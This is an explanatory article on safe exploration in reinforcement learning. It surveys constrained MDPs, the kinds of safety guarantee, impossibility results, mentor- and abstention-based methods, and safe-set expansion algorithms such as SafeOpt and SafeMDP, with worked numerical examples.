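# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: formal guarantees and empirical evidence

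## What is safe exploration, and what can be guaranteed about it?

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping a reinforcement learning agent from making harmful errors while it learns. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more. Some learning algorithms come with a theorem that the agent will stay within a stated safety limit throughout this process, but many others are supported only by experiments.

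*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for research on safe exploration. In one task, a small robot car with two independently driven wheels has to reach a goal while avoiding circular areas called hazards. At each time step, the agent receives the car's sensor readings (the state) and sends a command to the wheels (the action), and the simulator computes where the car goes next. The agent earns reward for moving towards the goal and more for reaching it, after which a new goal appears. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the simulator shuffles the layout before the next one. Ray and colleagues trained each car for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes.

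The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training means running the current policy, recording what happens and adjusting the policy. Early in training, the policy is close to random. Even driving straight requires coordinating both wheels, so the car moves erratically and sometimes drives through the hazards. This does no damage in the simulator because the hazards are only marked regions of the floor.

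### Why trial and error is dangerous outside a simulator

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) observes that common exploration methods do nothing to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max treats anything the agent has not yet tried as promising. In a video game, the worst result is lost points, but a physical agent can destroy itself, hurt somebody, or get stuck in a state it cannot leave.

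An agent can make many errors even when it learns a task well. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) tests DrQ-v2, a strong standard algorithm that learns from images, on a simulated task in which grass counted as unsafe. The agent reached the best average return on the task, but only after spending roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. Even then it did not avoid the grass entirely, because its training rewarded only return.

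Engineers often avoid the problem by training in simulation or on a fixed set of recorded data (offline reinforcement learning), so that the agent never acts on the real system while it learns. This is the obvious choice where a good simulator or enough data exists. Ray and colleagues expected it to fall short for very complex systems and for tasks that involve people, which are hard to simulate accurately. Another common remedy is a hand-written override, such as a helicopter controller that climbs whenever the ground is too close. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, but they doubted that anyone could list everything that could go wrong for an agent running a power grid.

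### Where the problem came from

Research on risk in reinforcement learning goes back at least to the 1990s, but *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gave an early formal definition of safe exploration. A Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the process was ergodic, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other, so the agent can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore called a policy safe if an agent following it, when recalled at a random moment, could still return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability.

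Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety for whole policies and gave counterexamples to simpler definitions. For example, an agent may consider two versions of the world equally likely, each with a different route back. A return policy exists in either version, but setting out is still unsafe because the agent does not know which route to take. They also proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. They therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, which preserves safety but may rule out some useful exploration.

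Three years later, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. Its definition of safe reinforcement learning includes respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which combines two quite different requirements, safety while the agent is learning and safety once it is deployed. Amodei and colleagues then listed safe exploration among five practical research problems in AI safety, and called it arguably the most studied of them.

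Ray and colleagues rejected defining safety as the ability to return to earlier states, because that definition forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. They proposed that the field standardise on constraints instead.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Ray and colleagues described two drawbacks of subtracting a penalty from the car's reward to make it avoid hazards. First, designers can't work out the right size of penalty from a safety requirement before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to drive through hazards, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't limit unsafe behavior during training, even if the final policy is safe.

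A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two concerns apart. Besides the reward it has a cost, and a budget d that a person chooses. In the car task the cost is 1 for every step in which the car does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward in an episode under policy π, and J_c(π) for the expected total cost. The problem is then:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

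A policy is feasible if J_c(π) ≤ d in the true environment, and the feasible set contains all such policies. Ray and colleagues set d = 25, so a feasible policy averages at most 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000. A policy that parks the car on an empty patch of floor is feasible but useless. The best policy is the feasible one with the highest expected reward. Many papers discount the future, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1. This matters for safety because later unsafe steps then count for less. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at t = 500 adds less than 0.01 to the total.

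If the agent knew how the car moved and where the hazards were, it could compute the feasible set before setting off. Without this knowledge, it cannot be certain which policies are feasible, and running a policy to find out may break the constraint. The CMDP defines the target but, as Ray and colleagues noted, does not specify how to explore without violations.

### When, over what, and how surely

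Two algorithms that are both "safe" in a CMDP can offer very different protection, depending on when the constraint must hold, over what stretch of behaviour, and with what certainty.

Guarantees differ first in when they apply. An algorithm with a guarantee only at convergence can let the car exceed its budget in each of its first 3,000 episodes and stay within it for the other 7,000, because the guarantee covers only the policy that learning settles on. Safe exploration requires the constraint to hold in all 10,000. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) records which kind of guarantee each of a set of representative algorithms has. Eighteen of them learn by interacting with the environment under a limit on expected cumulative cost, the form of constraint just defined. Of these, twelve have no safety guarantee, five have one only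 at convergence, and one, DOPE, also has one during training.

A safety guarantee that holds "throughout training" may not cover every policy the agent executes. Some algorithms try out extra policies near the current one to find out which way to adjust it, and a theorem about the main sequence of policies need not apply to these trials. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which is about training language models on human judgements, therefore requires every policy the agent executes, including the extra ones, to satisfy the constraints.

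Whether a policy counts as safe also depends on the stretch of behaviour over which cost is measured. Suppose the car has a budget of 25 and two possible policies. The first has a cost of exactly 25 in every episode. The second has a cost of zero in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth, when the car spends a quarter of the episode in a hazard. Its average cost is (9 × 0 + 250) / 10 = 25, so it also satisfies the constraint exactly.

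| Policy | Expected cost per episode | Episodes that cost more than 25 | Episodes with any unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 25 | none | all |
| 0 in nine episodes, 250 in the tenth | 25 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

The two policies have the same expected cost. Only the first meets a rule that no episode may cost more than 25, and only the second meets a rule that at least nine in ten episodes must be free of unsafe steps. Both fail if no unsafe steps are allowed, as with a limit on the dose of a drug. Which policy is safer therefore depends on the rule, which is why Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limits on expected cost and limits on the probability of an accident are not equivalent.

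The first kind can imply the second, because the probability that an episode contains an unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to connect the two formulations. Setting d = 0.1 therefore ensures that at most one episode in ten contains an unsafe step. A budget of 25 gives no such assurance, because it only bounds the probability by 25, and a probability never exceeds 1. However, d = 0.1 also excludes the second policy in the table, even though that policy meets the one-in-ten limit.

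Algorithms that limit the cost of each step tend to guarantee safety during training. Wachi and colleagues list ten algorithms that require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1, and they report that nine of these have a guarantee that covers training. They also show how to turn a strict budget for an episode into a limit on each step by tracking how much of the budget remains. If a car has used 20 of its 25 units, its next step may cost at most 5. The usual drawback of stricter constraints is lower reward.

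An average can also cover the whole of training. Ray and colleagues score a training run by its cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 25 / 1,000 = 0.025. They note that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a long run can dilute high costs early in training.

Finally, the certainty of a guarantee involves two sources of chance that are easy to confuse. Episodes vary because the layout is random, so the same policy may incur cost in one episode and none in another. Learning also involves chance, because the agent has seen only a limited sample of data, which may have misled it. An expected-cost constraint averages over the variation between episodes. The phrase "with probability 1 − δ", where δ is a small number that the user picks, usually includes the chance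 that the data misled the agent.

The recent algorithm SOOPER shows how the answers combine. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) proved that, under their assumptions, it satisfies the CMDP constraint in every episode of learning with probability at least 1 − δ. That constraint limits expected cost, so the theorem by itself still allows an occasional episode well over budget. SOOPER does, however, keep a running total of cost within each episode and switch to a cautious policy when the budget is in danger.

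Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, proved a stricter guarantee for a smaller class of problems, those with finitely many states and known dynamics. With probability at least 1 − δ, their agent, which could be a rover on unfamiliar terrain, stays above a safety threshold for the entire training run. With δ = 0.05, a run has at most a one-in-twenty chance of containing a violation, but the theorem doesn't limit how bad such a run may be.

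A safety guarantee can also weaken as learning continues. Mestres and colleagues prove a safety bound that holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄ over K policy updates, where δ̄ is the failure probability allowed for each update. If δ̄ is 0.0001, the guaranteed probability falls to 90% after 1,000 updates and to zero after 10,000. The bound also permits the limit to be exceeded by a small margin that depends on the errors in the agent's estimates. A user who wants no excess would have to tighten the constraint by that margin beforehand.

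### From no guarantee to a hard one

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts methods into three levels by how firm the safety assurance is and what a user must supply to get it.

Soft constraints provide the weakest level of safety. They include safety only in the agent's optimisation problem, as a penalty or a CMDP constraint, and leave the agent free to try any action. These methods can be unsafe during training, especially at the start, and they usually produce a safer policy without a formal guarantee. Their main advantage is that they need no model of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues place most research on safe reinforcement learning in this category.

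Methods with probabilistic guarantees give the agent a model with uncertainty estimates, or have it learn one from data. The agent takes only actions that are safe with high probability under that model, so it can still take an unsafe one. Several of these methods start with a small set of states known to be safe and enlarge it as the agent collects measurements.

Hard guarantees, at the top, hold during both training and use. They require a model that covers everything the real system might do that affects safety. For the car, a verifier would compute every position a wheel command could lead to, allowing for wheel slip and sensor error. It would approve the command only if every one of those positions is outside the hazards and has a safe next command. If the model is right, the verifier never approves a dangerous command, though it may reject a harmless one. Krasowski and colleagues state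 that the approach does not apply where no such model exists.

A single machine can have constraints at different levels. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, use nearly the same scale and note that limits on a robot's motors are typically hard constraints, while limits on where it is allowed to go may be soft. The questions about time and scope still apply, since a probabilistic guarantee may concern every step or only an average.

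Stronger guarantees require more knowledge, and all of them depend on assumptions about the environment. According to Wendl and colleagues, this has split the field between methods with theorems, which often struggle with complex tasks, and methods that scale to such tasks but typically fail to ensure safety during learning. For a robot with many joints, or a site that nobody has modelled, the only practical methods may be those supported by experiments rather than proof. Their value depends on how much the experiments can show, and on how useful a theorem is to someone who cannot check whether its assumptions are true.

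## Why does every guarantee need assumptions?

No algorithm can guarantee safe exploration in every environment, because an agent cannot learn from its own experience what an untried action will do. For example, a rover might be in either of two environments that are identical except for what happens on a slope it has never descended. In both, a familiar route earns 0.5 units of reward per step. In the good environment, the slope leads to ground where the rover earns 1 unit per step from then on. In the fatal environment, the rover overturns on the slope and earns nothing more.

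Until the rover descends the slope, it collects the same data whether the slope is fatal or leads to a better route, so its probability p of ever descending is the same in both environments. It overturns with probability p in the fatal environment and stays on the inferior route with probability 1 − p in the good one. If a designer allows the rover to overturn in at most 5% of runs, it will miss the better route in at least 95% of runs in the good environment. A better algorithm or more data from the familiar route would not change this.

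Waiting does not help either. An agent's regret is the total reward of the best policy minus the agent's own. If the rover descends at step τ out of T, its regret is 0.5(τ − 1) in the good environment and 0.5(T − τ + 1) in the fatal one. These add up to 0.5T for every τ, and also if the rover never descends. Every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least T/4 in one of the two environments, which is an average of at least 1/4 per step however large T is.

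*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a version of this puzzle the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A similar conflict arises with explicit safety constraints. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi et al., 2024) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both satisfy its constraints in every episode with high probability and have sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This is true even of simple bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions and the state never changes.

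Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, either because the environment is ergodic or because someone resets the agent. A user can usually check this assumption before learning begins, for example by noting that a simulator can be reset but an overturned rover cannot. Some theorems make the assumption less obviously, by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current state. Plaut and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent that has entered Hell, where all actions are equally bad, then counts as a success.

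### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this lenient standard is dangerous to pursue. The agents it studies never restart, and their environments may depend on the entire history of interaction. The only restriction is that the environment's probabilities are computable. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected discounted future reward converges to the best available from its current situation.

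The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Under these conditions, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself.

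The proof extends the two-environment argument. Suppose the agent keeps having the chance to press a certain button but presses it only ten times. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh press, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's data are the same in both, so in the other environment it also never makes the eleventh press and misses that reward, which violates the definition of asymptotic optimality. The theorem excludes heavens because an agent already earning the maximum reward would miss nothing by not pressing. The agent must therefore repeat every course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity recurs. If a course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, which falls to zero as k grows.

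The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed, so it provides little information about any particular length of training. It also applies only to agents that must eventually do well in every computable environment. A Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability for each possible environment and maximises expected reward, can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up that aim. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 up to some unknown step and 1 afterwards, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to the reward staying at 0 forever. Testing the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never testing it. After a failed test at step 100, another test is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops testing. Whether such an agent stops before it finds a trap depends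 on its initial probabilities, which are an assumption about the world.

### Knowing the constraint, the neighbourhood or a fallback

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) classifies theoretical work on safe exploration by the assumption it uses to avoid the Heaven or Hell problem. The main groups assume full prior knowledge of the constraint, a safe fallback, or help from a mentor, and the paper adds the option of abstaining. Work in several of these groups also assumes smoothness, meaning that similar situations have similar outcomes. Algorithms that expand a set of states known to be safe rely on smoothness too.

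An agent that fully knows the constraint does not need to learn what is dangerous. A rover programmed with the rule that slopes above 20 degrees are fatal can avoid them. Before learning begins, a user can compare such a rule with accident records and expert opinion, but this tests the rule only against hazards that somebody has thought of.

Smoothness lets the agent draw conclusions about actions it has not tried. If the rover has safely descended a 10-degree slope, an 11-degree slope should be nearly as safe. The theorems express this with a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much safety can change per degree. A user can test the initial safe set by operating the rover there. Measurements can also show that a proposed L is too small, but no finite number of them can show that it is large enough. As in the two-environment problem, a smooth function and one with a narrow pit between the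 measured points give the same data. Only outside knowledge, such as the physics of the machine, can rule out the pit.

A fallback policy helps if its expected cost is strictly below the budget, and the gap between the two is called its slack. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an agent that knows such a policy can satisfy the constraint in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ and still have sublinear regret. The main term of their regret bound is inversely proportional to the slack, so a tenth of the slack makes that term ten times larger.

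The robot car with a budget of 25 shows why slack is useful. Suppose its fallback costs 15 per episode on average and no episode can cost more than 1,000. If the car runs an arbitrary new policy with probability q and the fallback otherwise, its expected cost is at most 15(1 − q) + 1,000q, which is within 25 if q is at most 10/985, or about 1%. The car can therefore run any policy in one episode out of a hundred and still meet the constraint. The algorithm of Stradi and colleagues randomises in this way between a new policy and the known safe one. However, the calculation works only because the constraint limits an average and the cost has a ceiling, and it gives no protection against a single fatal action.

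According to Stradi and colleagues, applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. A user can check a fallback like this by running it many times and averaging the cost, but the result is a statistical estimate that applies only to the conditions tested.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor can advise the agent about an untried action without anyone having to try it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether an agent can keep this protection while asking less and less often. At each step the agent sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what their own fixed policy would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the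 product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

The agent also needs a basis for applying an old answer to a new input. The paper assumes local generalization, which means that acting on the mentor's answer for a similar input changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

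This alone is not enough. In the worst case, if an algorithm's number of questions grows more slowly than T, its regret approaches 1, so the mentor is sure to survive and the agent almost sure not to. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections whose correct actions are unrelated. Suppose that L = 1 and the agent faces a million inputs, spread evenly between 0 and 1 over 100,000 sections, but asks only 10,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections receive no question, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of those. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 2.5 in a million, but after about 450,000 of them, the agent's chance of surviving is about one in three.

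A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The algorithm limits the number of mistakes with a standard method called Hedge, which gives every candidate policy a weight, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights. It limits the harm from each mistake by asking for help unless the mentor has already recommended the chosen action for a nearby input. Together, these methods make the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero as T grows.

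They do so very slowly if the inputs have many dimensions. With n dimensions, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for a million steps is about 100,000 questions when n = 1 and about 720,000 when n = 10. With its logarithmic factor included, the bound on regret after a million steps is still above 1 when n = 10, so it does not rule out even a 100% chance of catastrophe.

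Plaut and colleagues (2025) extended the method to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, in which the agent must also earn reward. They measure regret against a mentor who starts from the same state and acts independently, so if the agent enters Hell, all the reward it loses as a result counts as regret. Regret and the number of questions the agent asks both grow sublinearly, though "only barely" when n is large. The algorithm also needs exact distances between states. They liken this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building such a detector is still a major open problem.

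Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed a different rule for when an agent should defer to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, defers more often when the expected information gain is higher. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that reduced reward by 30 units per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred on about 7% of steps. However, Mentee has no overall safety guarantee, because it can still enter a trap when it acts on an incorrect model of the environment.

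In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) proved a guarantee that covers those steps too. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as −L. Once it is used to high rewards, it believes that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A mentor takes control whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. If L is at least 2^(K+C), the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the L required, and the bound on how often the agent defers for safety rises in proportion to L. No computer can run the agent exactly, and the rule also blocks harmless new events.

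All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so they don't rule out a catastrophe that the mentor would also cause. The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks, and must act safely from whatever situation the agent has got into. But the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, as long as they know a safe action. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

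A user can examine a mentor's record before learning begins, but that record covers only situations that arose under the mentor's control, and the agent may create situations it doesn't cover. The assumption of local generalization is as hard to confirm as any other smoothness assumption.

### Abstaining

Mentors are expensive, and there may not be enough of them for every deployed system. Liaw and Plaut therefore ask what an agent can achieve if its only protection is the option of doing nothing. Their agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. For each new input, it either commits to that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. They measure how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a reference point. Committing earns a positive reward at the reference point, and that reward changes by at most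 L per unit of distance. The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

Caution is necessary in this model because an algorithm that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough. But caution is not enough if all inputs lie at distance T. Committing may then earn 1 every time or lose about LT at the first attempt, so the agent faces the two-environment problem again.

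The algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the reference point and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each one until the rewards observed there show that committing is harmful, allowing for noise and for variation within the cube. From then on it abstains in that cube. The agent therefore makes some harmful choices inside the ball, but smoothness limits the expected loss from each one to at most L ln T, which is about 14L when T is a million steps.

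Regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs. The bound is the sum of a term of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) and T times the probability that an input falls outside the ball. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so a useful bound must be less than T. If we ignore constants, the first term falls below T only after about 25 million steps, even with one-dimensional inputs.

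Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable, because any fixed loss becomes tolerable if T is large enough. Their theorem therefore covers very large losses but not traps the agent can never escape.

It is often easy to check in advance whether abstaining is safe. A rover can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A user can also test the existing policy on familiar inputs. However, the algorithm needs the values of L and the noise level before it starts, and the user cannot learn from tests on familiar inputs how quickly the reward falls on less familiar ones.

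## How can an agent expand a set of states known to be safe?

An agent that knows a few safe actions, and a limit on how fast safety can change, can take measurements and work outwards to similar actions. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) gives the example of a drone that begins by hovering. Once it has gathered data, it flies slowly enough to stop before any obstacle, and it flies fast only after it has learned more.

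Many algorithms of this kind build on SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt chooses from a finite list of settings, such as electrode positions in a spinal implant. Each setting x has an unknown value f(x), and an agent that tries x observes f(x) plus noise. A setting is safe if f(x) ≥ h, for a threshold h that the user picks. The agent looks for the setting with the highest value and must never try an unsafe one.

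SafeOpt is designed for bandit problems, where trying one setting does not affect which settings the agent can try next. It can still tune a policy if each setting is a choice of policy parameters and the measured value is the policy's performance. Berkenkamp extended SafeOpt to handle several safety constraints at once and used it to tune a flying robot's controller.

### Error bars from a Gaussian process

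SafeOpt starts from an initial safe set and predicts the value of every other setting with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The user supplies a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how closely the values at two settings are related. From the measurements so far, the Gaussian process computes a prediction μ(x) and a predicted deviation σ(x), which is small near measured settings and large far from them. SafeOpt then calculates a lower and an upper bound on the true value:

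l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x).

It keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so the safe set never shrinks.

The multiplier β has to be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error bars contain the true values for all settings in all rounds. How large that is depends on the RKHS norm of f, which measures the function's complexity relative to the kernel. A function that rises and falls sharply over short distances has a large norm. The user must supply an upper bound B on the norm. Sui and colleagues set

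β² = 2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ),

where t is the round and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can give about f. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend more recent bounds that are much tighter. One of them is

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Here R is a bound on the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance the Gaussian process assumes (at most 1 in this version), and K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured settings.

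For example, let B = 10, let R, λ and δ all be 0.01, and let k(x, x) = 1. The newer formula gives a β of about 10.4 after one measurement and at most 11.0 after 20. Almost all of this comes from B, which the user had to supply before seeing any data. The original formula gives a β of about 260 in the first round. Even with the newer formula, one measurement leaves an error of up to 1.03 at the measured setting, and reducing this to 0.10 takes about 100 measurements there.

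### Certifying a new setting

SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ as safe if some setting x in the current safe set satisfies

l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings and L is the Lipschitz constant. The left-hand side is the lowest value that x′ could have if the error bars and L are correct.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the lower bound at a safe setting is 1.0, and we assume L = 2. The value can then fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot drop below 0 within a distance of 1.0/2 = 0.5. SafeOpt certifies every setting within that distance. But if the true L is 4, a setting at distance 0.5 could have a value of 1.0 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, and SafeOpt would still treat it as safe.

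Overestimating the constant slows learning. If the true constant is 2 and the user enters 4, the certified radius shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. With three parameters to tune, the certified volume around that setting falls to an eighth of its former size.

At the edge of the certified region, the rule guarantees a value of only 0, so the agent needs more measurements before it can go further. If it tries a setting at the edge and finds a lower bound of 0.6, SafeOpt certifies settings up to 0.3 beyond it. If the true value at the edge is 0, SafeOpt cannot certify anything new from that setting.

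In each round, SafeOpt has to choose between enlarging the safe set and looking for the best setting inside it. Expanders are certified settings that would certify at least one new setting if their true value equalled their upper bound. In the example, an upper bound of 1.4 would make the original setting an expander, because a true value of 1.4 would certify settings up to 0.7 away. Potential maximisers are settings in the safe set whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set. SafeOpt tries whichever expander or potential maximiser has the widest error bar.

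Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule, Safe-UCB, which always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. They used 100 random functions on a 50 × 50 grid, with 100 starting points for each. SafeOpt found better settings on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes did not try low-value settings at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum.

If the initial safe set, L, B and the noise bound are all correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries throughout the search is safe. After a finite number of rounds, its recommended setting also performs within ε of the best one it could safely reach. Halving ε makes the bound on the number of rounds at least four times larger.

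The best setting an agent can reach by expanding its safe set may be worse than the best safe setting overall. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with two safe regions separated by an unsafe gap. If SafeOpt starts in one region, it never finds a better optimum in the other.

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded muscle responses to 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable set, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose a configuration below the safety threshold.

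### The cost of valid error bars

Error bars wide enough to satisfy the theorem can prevent the agent from learning anything. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a newer formula for β on 100 random functions, 10,000 times each. With B set to the exact norm of 10, no run violated the constraint, but exploration never started in 30% of runs. When they doubled B to 20, which is still a valid bound, exploration never started in 68%. Earlier implementations avoided this problem by fixing β at a small value such as 2 or 3, but then the theorem no longer applies.

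*Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data instead of assuming a bound on it, and uses a statistical guarantee on the estimate to prove safety.

Fiedler and colleagues removed the norm from the safety rule. Their algorithm, LoSBO, certifies x′ if y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where y is a single measurement at x and E is the largest possible noise. The Gaussian process still influences which certified setting the agent tries next, but a bad prediction cannot make that choice unsafe. In the same experiment, LoSBO had no violations and failed to start in 0.018% of runs. Its safety depends only on L, E and the initial safe set.

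Sui and colleagues describe a variant that certifies a setting only if the setting's own lower bound is at least h. This variant does not need L, but it relies completely on the error bars and therefore on B.

### When the agent has to travel

To reach a location it has certified as safe, a rover has to drive there, so every location on the way must be safe too. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts SafeOpt to this constraint. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe.

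SafeMDP adds a state to the set the agent may visit only if it meets three conditions. The certification rule must show that the state is safe, the agent must be able to reach it in one step from the current set (reachability), and the agent must be able to return from it to the current set through certified states, in any number of steps (returnability).

Suppose a rover can descend a slope from its base A to B but cannot climb back up. Its only way back is through a valley C. If the rover has certified B but not C, then B is safe and reachable, but the rover must not go there because it might have no safe way back. Once the rover certifies C from measurements taken elsewhere, B passes all three tests and joins the set. C joins one round later, because the rover can reach it only from B.

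The requirement to return resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety. According to Turchetta and colleagues, that earlier method solves a large optimisation problem at every time step, which is slow even for small state spaces. SafeMDP needs less computation because it checks the safety of states separately from the routes between them.

### CoLSafe-MDP

Murali and colleagues kept this structure but replaced the Gaussian process, which requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates a state's safety by averaging the measurements taken within a fixed radius r of it. After each new measurement, the algorithm updates a few running totals for nearby states, so the amount of computation per measurement stays constant.

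In their experiments, all measurements within the radius have equal weight. With n of them, the estimate for a state differs from its true safety value by less than

Lr + (R/n) · √(1 + n) · √(2 ln((2N/δ) · √(1 + n))),

where R describes the size of the noise and N is the number of states. The term Lr is there because a measurement taken at distance r may differ from the value at the state itself by that much. The remaining term is due to noise and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

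One test uses a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain. The safety value of a cell is minus the tangent of its slope, and slopes steeper than 29 degrees are unsafe, so the threshold is about −0.55. With L = 0.08, r = 1, R = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.35 after one measurement and about 0.10 after 100, and this bound never falls below 0.08. If the first measurement of a cell indicates flat ground, the lower bound on its safety value is −0.35. The algorithm can then certify cells up to (0.55 − 0.35)/0.08 = 2.5 units away, if the rover can reach them and return.

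The safety proof first shows that all the error bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, by dividing δ equally among the states and the two unknown functions, reward and safety. It then uses induction to show that the agent stays safe if these bounds hold. The initial states are safe by assumption, and if every state in the current set is safe, any state that the rule adds is also safe. The agent therefore stays safe throughout training with probability at least 1 − δ.

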